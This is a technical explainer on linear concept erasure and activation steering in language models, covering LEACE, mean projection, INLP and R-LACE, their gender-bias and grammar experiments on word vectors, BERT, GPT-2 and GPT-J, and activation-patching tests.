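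Oracle LEACE can leave a trace of the label in the edited activation because its edit depends on the label. Suppose that a coordinate takes only whole-number values in both groups, and that the means differ by 0.5. After the edit, every value in group 1 ends in .75 and every value in group 0 ends in .25. A linear predictor still gains nothing, but a nonlinear one could recover every label. EleutherAI warns of this effect. In its preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE can't add information about the label because it computes its edit from the activation alone.

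### What adding δ guarantees

Steering is a different problem because the researcher wants to shift a concept without knowing how the model decodes it from its activations. In an earlier post on additive edits, EleutherAI modelled this unknown decoding as a linear predictor with score β·x + α. The model may be using a concept that is only related to the researcher's labels, and the labels may be noisy. The post assumes only that the predictor is useful, meaning it has a lower loss on those labels than the best constant guess.

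Every useful predictor then satisfies β·δ > 0. Suppose instead that β·δ were zero or negative, so that group 1's average score was no higher than group 0's. Replacing each text's score with its group's average can't raise the loss, by Jensen's inequality. Next, replace both group averages with the overall average, which can't lower group 1's score or raise group 0's. This doesn't raise the loss either, as long as the loss never rises with the score for texts in group 1 and never falls with it for texts in group 0, as is true of the logistic and hinge losses. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor, so that predictor wasn't useful.

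The converse also holds. Any β with β·δ > 0 gives a useful predictor after suitable rescaling and shifting.

Adding a positive multiple of δ therefore raises the score of every useful linear predictor, and no other direction is guaranteed to do so. In the running example, the probe direction is (0.33, 4). If a model read the concept along β = (4, −1), β would be useful at a suitable scale, because β·δ = 11. But the inner product of β with the probe direction is about −2.7, so steering along the probe direction would lower that model's score. EleutherAI calls δ "worst-case optimal" for this reason.

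The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect. The inner product β·δ can be positive but arbitrarily close to zero, so a given amount of steering has no guaranteed minimum effect. A researcher who knew β could get the largest effect per unit of length by adding a multiple of β instead. The theorem also does not cover side effects on other concepts that overlap with δ.

The theorem is also limited because the later layers of a transformer are not linear. They rescale activations, pass them through nonlinear functions and compare them with the activations of other tokens. Even if one later component reads the concept linearly, an edit can have little effect on the final output, and a large edit can reverse the effect. The theorem makes δ a sensible first choice when nothing is known about the component that reads the concept, but only experiments on running models can show how well it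 works.

EleutherAI notes in the post that difference-of-means read-outs have been unusually robust when the test texts differ from the training texts, but leaves the reason as an open question.

### Outliers and the difference between loss and accuracy

Haghighatkhah and colleagues objected that mean projection, which makes the group means equal, may leave the groups easy to separate when outliers pull a group's mean away from most of its points. This seems at first to contradict the theorem.

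Suppose activations have a single coordinate, with nine class A points at −1 and one at 9, and ten class B points at 0. Both class means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, and a logistic regression learns nothing. But a classifier that assigns everything below −0.5 to class A classifies 19 of the 20 points correctly.

The results are compatible because one concerns accuracy and the other logistic loss. The point at 9 adds one error to the accuracy count however far it lies from the threshold, but its logistic loss grows with that distance. A predictor with weight −1 and the same threshold has a loss of about 0.47 on each of the 19 points it classifies correctly and 9.5 on the outlier. Its average loss is 0.93, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. A smaller weight reduces the penalty on the outlier but also reduces the gains on the other points, and the best weight is zero.

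Equal class means do not usefully limit a linear classifier's accuracy. With 1,000 points per class, 999 of class A at −1 and one at 999, the same threshold would be 99.95% accurate. The abstract of *LEACE* describes the method as preventing all linear classifiers from detecting a concept, which is too broad if it includes classifiers chosen for their accuracy. A researcher who deleted the outlier and then ran logistic regression would find the threshold.

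The theorem therefore covers the most common test of erasure, which is to train a new logistic regression or SVM on the edited vectors. Its guarantee is weaker inside a running model, where a later neuron can act much like a threshold. Small neural networks have also recovered gender from word vectors after mean projection, which the theorem does not rule out.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues count misclassifications, so their remedy replaces each group's mean with its Tukey median, the point of greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest number of the group's data points on one side of any hyperplane through it, counting those on the hyperplane. In one dimension, the Tukey median is the ordinary median. Tukey median projection removes the direction from one group's Tukey median to the other's.

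In the example, δ is zero, so mean projection removes nothing. The class medians are −1 and 0, so Tukey median projection removes the only coordinate and makes the classes indistinguishable.

The method also comes with a guarantee about errors:

1. After the projection, the two groups' medians lie at the same point.
2. Take any linear classifier and slide its boundary, without rotating it, until it passes through that point.
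3. Each side of the boundary now contains at least as many points of each group as the depth of that group's median. Whichever side the classifier assigns to a group, that many of the group's points lie on the wrong side.
4. Sliding the boundary back can correct errors in one group only. The errors in the other group remain.

The number of errors is therefore at least the smaller of the two depths. The Tukey median of n points in d dimensions always has a depth of at least n/(d + 1). Haghighatkhah and colleagues also constructed point sets for which no single projection can force more than about n/d errors, where n is the size of the smaller group, so their method is close to optimal in the worst case.

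That worst-case guarantee is weak, however. Their word-vector experiments used 7,500 words per gender in 300 dimensions, where the bound guarantees at least 25 errors among 15,000 words, so a classifier could still be 99.8% accurate. For activations with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts per group, the bound guarantees only one error. When the groups are roughly symmetric, the medians are far deeper and the method does much better, but the means are usually good centres in that case too.

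The larger obstacle is that an exact Tukey median takes so long to compute that researchers would need an approximation. Efficient approximations may have a depth of only about n/d², which is less than one point in the word-vector example. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested only mean projection. Tukey median projection also leaves the class means unequal unless the line between the medians is parallel to δ, so by the equal-means theorem, a logistic regression can still use the difference to predict the class. Researchers who suspect outliers can, with less computation, plot the read-outs along δ, or recompute δ without the most extreme texts and check whether its direction changes.

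### Later theory: likelihood and switching

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use a statistical model to derive a direction closely related to δ. They take the difference between the two activations in each matched pair of texts and scale each difference dᵢ to length one. They assume that these unit vectors scatter around a true concept direction ℓ according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the analogue of a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. Its density at a unit vector x is proportional to exp(κ ℓ·x), where κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster.

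The maximum-likelihood estimate of ℓ is the direction that makes the observed differences most probable. The logarithm of the likelihood depends on ℓ only through its dot product with the sum of the scaled differences, so the best ℓ points along

d₁/‖d₁‖ + d₂/‖d₂‖ + … + dₙ/‖dₙ‖

For matched pairs, δ points in the direction of the same sum, but without dividing each difference by its length. If the differences are all about equally long, the two directions are nearly the same. Nguyen and Leng compared them in LLaMA-2 models for truthfulness and utility, using between 6 and 1,000 pairs. The two directions were much closer to each other than to a direction from principal component analysis, especially from the middle layers onwards. The likelihood argument gives a reason why plain subtraction works, provided that the differences cluster around one direction.

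Scaling also limits the influence of any single pair. In the earlier outlier example, the sum of scaled differences has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original direction, compared with 0.55 for the difference of means. But as with Tukey medians, removing any direction other than δ leaves the group means unequal. The scaled version is therefore better suited to steering with noisy pairs than to erasure.

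Researchers who steer a model away from a concept often project out the normalized difference of means. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is exactly LEACE when the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The LEACE formula above shows why, since w equals δ when S is the identity.

Raw activations don't meet this condition, so the result doesn't show that ordinary projection is the smallest possible edit in practice. Mean projection still removes all the linearly usable information, whatever the covariance. The methods differ only in how much else they change, which does depend on the covariance.

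The same paper extends the theory from erasing a concept to switching it. Here the edit must reverse the covariance between activation and label while changing the activations as little as possible. The solution, which Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch, moves each activation twice as far as LEACE does:

x′ = x − 2[w·(x − m) / (w·δ)] δ

When the two groups are the same size, this edit swaps their means. If the activations also have zero mean and identity covariance, the edit is a reflection across the hyperplane perpendicular to δ, a method researchers already used as a heuristic. Both edits are affine, so an engineer can build them into the model's weights without adding computation when the model runs.

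LEACE-Switch assumes that every text belongs to one of two opposed groups and that each group should be switched to the other. The first assumption fails if a dataset contains texts about women, men and the weather, and the second fails if an engineer wants to turn one concept into another without also doing the reverse. The MidSteer method, from the paper of the same name, makes neither assumption. Gaintseva and colleagues report that it switches concepts more reliably than ordinary steering in language models and image generators.

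## Erasure tests on stored word and sentence vectors

According to the equal-means theorem, removing δ should prevent a newly trained linear classifier from learning the concept. Researchers can check this on saved vectors without running a language model. They compute the edit, apply it to every vector, train a new classifier on the edited vectors and test it on held-out examples. A good edit lowers accuracy to that of always guessing the most common label, and changes little else.

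### Gender in word vectors

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiments of the 2020 INLP paper using mean projection. They used GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. The 7,500 words closest to "he" minus "she" formed the male class, and the 7,500 closest to "she" minus "he" formed the female class. A third, gender-neutral class contained 7,500 random words whose cosine similarity to "he" minus "she" was below 0.3.

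A linear classifier separated the unedited classes perfectly. One mean projection reduced its accuracy on male and female words to 50.6%, where chance is 50%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. With all three classes, mean projection removed two directions and reduced accuracy to 34.18%, where chance is 33.3%. INLP reached 34.9% after 12 rounds.

This is an easy test for a method that removes one direction, because a word's class depends on its position along the "he" minus "she" direction, so a single direction separates the classes by construction. The experiment is good evidence that one projection can replace 14 rounds of INLP here, but weaker evidence that it can do so for concepts that people labelled independently of the vectors.

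Ravfogel and colleagues built their word lists the same way, and removing a single direction with R-LACE lowered accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. Removing more directions had no further effect. In the same test, accuracy was still above chance after INLP had removed 20 directions, so the number of rounds INLP needs evidently depends on details of the setup.

They also tested the word-pair method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Removing up to ten of its principal components had no significant effect on the accuracy of a new gender classifier. The theory makes this less surprising, since an estimate of δ from a few word pairs would have to be very accurate to erase the gap between the means.

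### Side effects and a control with random projections

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested how much each method disturbed unrelated words by looking up the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and 35 rounds of INLP changed 43. For 22 gendered first names, mean projection changed 24 of 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. Some change is desirable for these names, because names of the other gender should move closer. The 24 new neighbours after mean projection included 14 other first names, five of them of the opposite gender. INLP mostly brought in surnames and rare words. For example, it changed the nearest neighbour of "robert" from "richard" to "pattinson".

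INLP seemed to do better on two other measures. The first, SimLex-999, is a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity, and the score is the correlation between their ratings and the similarity of the vectors. The score was 0.373 for the unedited vectors, 0.385 after mean projection and 0.489 after INLP. The second, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares how close two sets of words, such as career and family words, lie to male and female names. A score of zero means no difference in association.

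| WEAT word sets | Unedited | Mean projection | INLP, 1 round | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.278 | 0.008 |
| Maths and art | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.347 | 0.084 |
| Science and art | 0.467 | 0.110 | 0.203 | −0.310 |

The 2020 INLP paper suggested that similarity scores rise because the vectors contain a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. If so, INLP's later rounds might be removing traces of gender that mean projection misses. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by replacing the later rounds with projections along random directions, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

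| Edit | Mean SimLex-999 score |
|---|---|
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |

Random projections produce most of the gain without targeting gender. INLP's score rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already close to chance. The improvement therefore seems to come from removing dimensions in general. However, the researchers weighted the random directions towards those in which the word vectors vary most, so the sample was not typical of the whole space.

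On WEAT, mean projection followed by random projections matched INLP for career and family words. Its score was slightly higher for maths and art, and near zero for science and art, where INLP had reversed the bias. Random projections alone slightly raised most of the scores, so a step aimed at gender has to come first. Small differences between WEAT scores mean little, because each set has only eight words and INLP's scores fell, rose and fell again over successive rounds.

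A fairer comparison removes the same number of directions with each method. Ravfogel and colleagues removed one direction with each and measured the result using a standardized version of the WEAT score. For maths and art words, R-LACE lowered the score from 1.57 to 0.80 and INLP lowered it to 1.10, while the word-pair method left it almost unchanged at 1.56.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

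A more practical test uses short online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. A classifier predicts the occupation, and researchers check whether it recognizes, say, female surgeons as reliably as male ones. For each occupation y, they take the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, and subtract the same share for men. They then combine the differences into one number:

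gap = √( (1/28) Σ (share correct for women in y − share correct for men in y)² )

A gap of zero means equal recognition in every occupation. Three papers ran this test on BERT vectors, using the final-layer activation at the [CLS] token that opens the text. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared mean projection with up to 300 rounds of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with INLP at 1 and 100 directions, and *LEACE* tested the closed-form method of the same name.

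| Edit | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, by occupation | 28 | – | 74.7% → 75.2% | 0.153 → 0.087 |
| INLP, 300 rounds | up to 300 | – | 74.7% → 74.7% | 0.153 → 0.065 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 99.3% → 52.5% | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 99.3% → 52.8% | 79.1% → 77.3% | 0.145 → 0.102 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.3% → 99.0% | 79.1% → 79.1% | 0.145 → 0.137 |
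| INLP | 100 | 99.3% → 53.2% | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| LEACE | 1 | chance | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, occupation classifier refitted | 1 | chance | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The starting gaps differ between the papers, so the final gaps are comparable only within each paper. In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. Lowering gender-prediction accuracy to about that level reduced occupation accuracy by 0.3 percentage points with one R-LACE direction and by 7 points with 100 INLP directions.

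Mean projection reduced the BERT gap less than INLP did. The text of the 2022 paper gives reductions of 52.2% for mean projection and 64.3% for INLP, but these percentages are calculated from the starting gap of a different representation, 0.182. From BERT's own starting gap of 0.153, the reductions are about 43% and 58%. The unedited occupation accuracy of 74.7% is also doubtful, since it equals the INLP figure and is more than four points below the figures in the other two papers.

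INLP's advantage may again come partly from removing more dimensions. When Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove 100 directions instead of one, the gap fell from 0.109 to 0.102, close to INLP's 0.099, although removing one direction had already reduced gender accuracy to chance. A random-projection control on the biographies would test this, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran that control only on word vectors.

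They also tested two simpler representations. With averaged FastText word vectors, mean projection did slightly better than INLP, reducing the gap from 0.172 to 0.092, compared with 0.103 for INLP, and keeping occupation accuracy two points higher. With plain word counts, they report that mean projection reduced the gap from 0.182 to 0.001. This result is hard to believe because the test set has about 3,500 biographies per occupation, so even a perfectly fair classifier would show a gap of about 0.014 by chance.

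### Why the gap survives when gender is unreadable

In several of these tests, a linear classifier could no longer predict gender, yet much of the occupation gap remained. The reason is that the gap compares women and men within each occupation, while δ compares all women with all men. Suppose that the mean activations of women and men differ by the same vector g in every occupation. Women and men also work in different occupations, which adds a second vector h to the overall difference:

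δ = g + h

Removing δ equalizes the overall means, but the means within each occupation still differ by g − (g·u)u, where u is the unit vector along δ. If g and h are perpendicular and equal in length, the difference within each occupation keeps 71% of its length.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a separate difference of means for each occupation and removing all 28. This targets g directly, which may be why their gap fell more than R-LACE's. But it can leave h in place, so a linear classifier could still predict gender from occupation. A researcher has to choose between hiding gender altogether and treating women and men in the same job alike, because the two aims require removing different directions.

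In *LEACE*, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 at first, but rose to 0.158 after the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors. The refitted classifier could learn to use the differences that remained within occupations. The final reduction of 20% is similar to the 25% that R-LACE achieved by removing one direction, also with a refitted classifier. When Ravfogel and colleagues first trained BERT itself to predict occupations, removing one direction barely changed the gap, from 0.123 to 0.117. They concluded that the link between predicting gender and treating the genders unequally is "not clear cut".

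### Amnesic probing

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing to tell the two cases apart:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the activations contain the information.
2. Erase the information and measure how much worse the model predicts words.
3. Erase the same number of random directions instead. This should do less damage.
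4. Erase the information, then supply the correct labels. The predictions should recover.

Elazar and colleagues erased information with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They erased three kinds of grammatical label: a word's dependency relation (such as subject or object), its fine-grained part of speech, and its coarse part of speech. For mean projection, they computed one direction per label by subtracting the mean vector of all other words from the mean vector of the words with that label.

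| | Dependency (41 labels) | Fine part of speech (45) | Coarse part of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Directions removed** | | | |
| INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Mean projection and LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| **Probe accuracy** | | | |
| Unedited | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 11.4% | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| INLP | 9.7% | 10.8% | 33.9% |
| Mean projection | 14.3% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
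| LEACE | 14.3% | 16.3% | 25.9% |
| **Word-prediction accuracy (94.1% unedited)** | | | |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random directions, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random directions, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| **Word-prediction accuracy with correct labels supplied** | | | |
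| INLP | 87.1% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Mean projection | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

All three methods brought the probe's accuracy close to what it would get by always guessing the most common label. Accuracy below that level doesn't indicate more thorough erasure, because a classifier that had learned nothing could still reach that level by always guessing the most common label.

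Mean projection lowered word-prediction accuracy by 7 to 29 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions barely changed it. Most of the drop was on function words such as determiners and conjunctions, which depend heavily on grammar. INLP nearly destroyed BERT's predictions in two of the three cases, but removing random directions in those cases did even more damage, so those two results aren't evidence that BERT uses the information.

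However, the random control was biased against INLP because it removed more dimensions than INLP did. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions deletes everything, and removing 765 leaves only three dimensions. INLP's directions overlap, so removing the 779 it found for dependency labels eliminated only 629 independent dimensions. A fairer control would remove 629 random dimensions. The control is arguably biased in favor of mean projection, because directions between class means tend to carry more of the activations' variation than random ones do.

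INLP's results also vary between runs. For fine-grained parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues found that INLP did more damage than removing random directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the opposite, in a run where INLP needed more directions. Mean projection and LEACE always give the same result on the same data.

In the last step, supplying the correct labels after mean projection or LEACE raised accuracy above the unedited model's 94.1% for all three kinds of label. After INLP, accuracy exceeded that level only for coarse parts of speech. The labels can therefore help the model more than the erased information did, so full recovery is weak evidence that nothing else was lost. Comparing the methods is more useful, because accuracy with dependency labels recovered least after INLP, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information.

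LEACE disturbed BERT less than mean projection for all three kinds of label. Erasing dependency labels lowered word-prediction accuracy by 7.3 points with LEACE and 14.6 with mean projection. Both methods remove everything a linear predictor can use, so the extra loss with mean projection probably comes from damage to other information. A researcher who used only mean projection could therefore overestimate how much BERT relies on grammar. LEACE also disturbed BERT less when a mask hid the word that BERT had to predict. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend starting with mean projection because it takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts. The figures come from single runs, but the researchers saw similar results when they repeated some of them.

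The difference can become much larger when researchers erase a concept at every layer. *LEACE* compares its method with spectral attribute removal, which projects out the same directions as mean projection, for erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models. The prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral removal, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Part of the difference may arise because spectral removal, unlike the centred form of mean projection, omits the constant that restores the overall mean.

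The choice of erasure method can also change the layers at which a concept seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions compared with LEACE's 17, had its largest effect at layer 6.

### Nonlinear classifiers still recover gender

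A nonlinear classifier can still predict gender after any of these methods. After one mean projection on GloVe, a neural network with one hidden layer identified a word's gender class with 81.6% accuracy, and after 35 rounds of INLP it reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues found accuracies above 90% after R-LACE with a small neural network and with a nonlinear SVM. The higher accuracies probably come from a different setup, since R-LACE and mean projection remove almost the same direction.

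For example, if half the words in one class score +1 on some coordinate and half score −1, while every word in the other class scores 0, the two classes have the same mean on that coordinate. A linear predictor gains nothing from the coordinate, but a network that computes its absolute value separates the classes perfectly.

Words that had the same gender bias before erasure also still cluster locally afterwards, even when no straight boundary separates the classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the 100 nearest neighbours of each word in a list of stereotyped occupations. Before erasure, 85.2% of the neighbours shared the occupation's gender bias. Mean projection reduced this to 74.5% and INLP to 73.4%, both well above the 50% expected if no bias remained.

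Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise passing edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. *LEACE* warns that even then, if the classifier has many labels, a second classifier trained on its output probabilities can recover the concept.

Training a network against one nonlinear classifier may not stop others from recovering the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict occupations and to keep a second network from predicting gender. The second network's accuracy fell almost to chance during training, but new classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could encode a concept like an encrypted message, and no feasible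 test would detect it.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, set out conditions under which complete erasure is possible. They train two networks together. An encoder turns the activation x into a new vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. The training loss has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · (dependence between z and c)

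The first part keeps everything about x except the label in z, because the decoder needs that information to rebuild x. The second part, weighted by λ, keeps the label out of z. It uses a statistical measure that is zero only when z and c are fully independent.

The proof assumes that each activation is a combination of the concept and some other content, that the two are independent, and that the activation determines both. In terms of mutual information I (how much one variable reveals about another) and entropy H (how uncertain a variable is),

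I(x; z) = I(c; z) + I(x; z | c) = 0 + H(x | c)

The first term is zero because z is independent of c. The second equals H(x | c) because z and c together determine x. So z contains no information about the concept but keeps all the information in x that the concept does not supply.

Biographies violate the independence assumption because a person's occupation, which erasure should preserve, is also a clue to their gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that erasure and preservation can't both be perfect when the assumption fails. In their simulations, small violations caused only small losses. The guarantee also applies only if training reaches both goals exactly, which a finite dataset can't ensure.

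Simai and colleagues still improved on earlier nonlinear methods. On biographies encoded with BERT, they reduced gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping occupation accuracy at about 74%. At a similar gender accuracy, the previous best method, Obliviator, kept occupation accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the occupation labels. On a small LLaMA model, the new method kept occupation accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

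That comparison includes INLP as a baseline but not mean projection or LEACE, so it doesn't show how much occupation accuracy nonlinear protection loses relative to removing δ. Mean projection is also more practical when the edited vector has to go back into a language model, because it returns a vector in the original activation space. z belongs to a new space, and the decoder can map it back to the original one only by putting a concept label back in.

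## Interventions on gender inside GPT-2 and GPT-J

A classifier trained on stored vectors shows what information the vectors contain, but not whether the language model uses it. To find out, a researcher has to edit the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. Fabien did this for gender in 2022, first in GPT-2 and then in the larger GPT-J. The work is early and informal. He published it in forum posts in which he asked readers for help and suggestions, and later corrected or qualified some of his conclusions.

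### Removing one direction from GPT-2

Fabien started with the 48-layer version of GPT-2, whose activations have 1,600 dimensions. He recorded the activations between layers 23 and 24 on sentences about men and women, and trained a linear classifier on them that was 95% accurate. He then erased the classifier's direction, which amounts to one round of INLP, but a new classifier trained on the edited activations was still 90% accurate. The edit also had almost no effect on the text GPT-2 generated. He had to remove more than five dimensions to affect the model's ability to use gender.

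Removing a single R-LACE direction instead reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 50%. GPT-2's behaviour also changed more, and it sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

The probe and R-LACE directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the R-LACE direction was exactly δ, erasing the probe direction left √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of the gap between the group means. That would help explain why a new classifier did nearly as well as the first.

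R-LACE found a direction along which the groups' activations differed by a large amount, while the probe found one along which they differed slightly but crisply. This agrees with the theory. The gap between the group means along a unit vector v is v·δ, which is largest when v points along δ, so a method that approximates δ should find large differences. Fabien initially reported the two results the wrong way round because he had swapped the titles of two charts, and he concluded that GPT-2 relied on small, crisp differences. He later credited the mean-projection paper by Haghighatkhah and colleagues with a satisfying explanation.

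He repeated the experiment with left-wing and right-wing politics in place of gender and got the same pattern.

### Reversing the direction

Fabien measured the effect on GPT-2's output by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about men and women, relative to the larger of the two. A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means the strongest possible preference for the matching pronoun, and a negative score means the wrong pronoun is more likely. The unedited model scored 0.87. If the score is the difference between the probabilities divided by the larger one, which fits his description, the matching pronoun was nearly eight times as likely as the other.

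| Component along the direction | Score with the R-LACE direction | Score with the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Unchanged | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Set to the median | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Reversed around the median | −0.29 | 0.68 |

Erasing the R-LACE direction had about three times the effect of erasing the probe direction. Even at 0.73, the matching pronoun was almost four times as likely as the other, although a linear classifier could no longer tell the groups apart. GPT-2's later layers are nonlinear, so they can use differences that a linear classifier can't. Equal overall means also don't guarantee equal means within each type of sentence, just as the biographies of women and men still differed within occupations.

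Fabien tried reversing the component after a commenter objected that it may be easy to find a direction whose removal breaks a model. Damage alone could move the score towards 0 by making GPT-2 stop distinguishing gender, but it would not normally make the model prefer the opposite pronoun. Reversing the R-LACE component did make GPT-2 prefer the opposite pronoun, so the direction must carry information that the model uses to choose pronouns. In one small test, the prompt insulted someone called Ezra and ended with the word "Yesterday". The unedited model referred to Ezra as male in all three completions, the model with the component set to the median in two, and the model with the component reversed in none.

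Doubling the R-LACE component should have strengthened the preference, but it lowered the score slightly. Fabien suspected that the edit disrupted too much else in the model. He computed the scores on the same sentences he used to find the directions, so they may overstate the effect on new text.

The sample completions Fabien published suggest that the R-LACE edit affected more than gender. He generated nine texts with each version of the model, using the same random seeds. Erasing the probe direction left five of the nine unchanged, while erasing the R-LACE direction left only one unchanged. Three of the nine continued a story about unicorns, and R-LACE changed all three. A changed completion isn't necessarily worse, because a slight change in probabilities can alter the rest of the text. He had the impression that texts unrelated to gender took longer to diverge.

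### GPT-Neo and unrelated abilities

OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. The model might therefore have learned to store the same information in several places, in which case removing one direction would have little effect. To test this, Fabien repeated the experiment on GPT-Neo-125M, a smaller model that he believed had been trained without dropout. The probe and R-LACE differed in much the same way, so dropout is probably not the cause.

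In GPT-Neo, however, R-LACE found a direction along which the activations were extremely large, and erasing it impaired the model on every topic. Fabien didn't know why. Because its values are so large, the direction may carry a lot of information besides gender, which the edit also removes. δ could have the same problem, since if one coordinate takes very large values, even a slight imbalance between two sets of texts can produce a large difference of means along it. A drop in classifier accuracy wouldn't reveal this damage, so researchers also need to test an edited model on unrelated text.

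### The patching test

For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Fabien used activation patching. He began by stating precisely what it would mean for a direction to encode a concept. At a given layer, it should be possible to split every activation into two parts:

x = c + r

Here c is the component along the direction and r is everything at right angles to it. If the direction encodes gender, c depends only on gender and r depends only on other properties of the text, so two sentences that differ only in gender have the same r.

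To test this, Fabien patched c from "but her favorite color is" (A) into "but his favorite color is" (B), using the same direction at every token position. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then make the same next-word prediction as it does for A.

Fabien scored the result by following the probability p of one telling word, here "pink":

success rate = (log p_patched − log p_B) / (log p_A − log p_B)

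A success rate of 0 means the patch left the probability unchanged, and 1 means it moved the probability to its value after A. Suppose "pink" has a probability of 1% after A and 0.01% after B. If patching raises it from 0.01% to 0.1%, the success rate is 0.5, because 0.1% is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

Fabien limited every score to the range from 0 to 1. This prevents a few extreme cases from dominating the average, but it also hides overshooting, since a patch that makes "pink" far too likely still scores 1.

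The test measures the effect of patching along a direction, which is different from how accurately that direction classifies activations. Suppose A's activation minus B's is δ. Patching along a unit vector v then moves B's activation by (δ·v)v. If v has a cosine similarity of c with δ, the patch covers only c² of the distance from B to A along δ, and also moves the activation perpendicular to δ. For the cosine similarity of 0.6 found in GPT-2, the patch covers 36% of the distance.

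In the running two-dimensional example, δ is (3, 1) and the probe direction is (0.33, 4). Patching along the probe direction moves the activation by (0.10, 1.24) instead of (3, 1). The success rate would be 3% if the log probability of "pink" depended linearly on the first coordinate alone, and 124%, capped at 100%, if it depended linearly on the second alone. The probe direction classifies equally well in both cases.

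Patching along δ would give the full (3, 1) and score 100% whichever coordinate the model used. In practice, δ also scores below 100% because real pairs don't all differ by the same vector.

### From simple sentences to harder ones and French

Fabien computed the directions from simple sentences in which "She took" or "He took" leads to "her" or "his". He wrote five training patterns and eleven test patterns of varying difficulty, with many ways to fill them in, and kept the two sets of sentences separate. He ran the comparison separately at each of five layers of GPT-J.

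The probe direction did poorly at patching, hardly better than two directions that need no labelled texts. One was the she-he direction, the difference between the vectors that the model uses to score "she" and "he" as the next word. The other was the direction in which a tiny change to the activation most increases "she" relative to "he". Fabien tentatively attributed the probe's failure to the activations for the gender sentences forming several clusters instead of two.

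R-LACE worked relatively well and was the only one of these four directions that carried over to harder sentences. In some, the gendered word predicted a stereotyped colour, as in "Her favorite color is". In others, a stereotyped activity predicted the pronoun, as in "Arden loves to dance, but" compared with "Arden loves to fight, but". R-LACE also had some success with French sentences, although it was trained only on English.

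Fabien treated the activation at every token position as a separate training example, including the one at the pronoun itself. A direction could therefore succeed on the simple sentences by exchanging "She" for "He", without affecting any broader representation of gender. The harder tests give better evidence that the direction represents something more general than those tokens, because the sentences about Arden contain no pronoun to exchange and French has different pronouns.

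However, the Arden sentences are a strange test of gender because "dance" and "fight" differ in many other ways. A direction that passes the test may represent only a stereotype about activities.

### Causal direction extraction

The patching score is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in the direction would change the result. Fabien used this to train a direction on the patching test itself, and called the method causal direction extraction (CDE). It needs matched pairs of sentences, A and B, and works as follows:

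1. Start with a direction d of length one.
2. For each pair, patch A's component along d into B's activation.
3. Compare the model's predictions for the next token with its predictions for the unedited A.
4. Adjust d by gradient descent to make the two sets of predictions more similar, and repeat.

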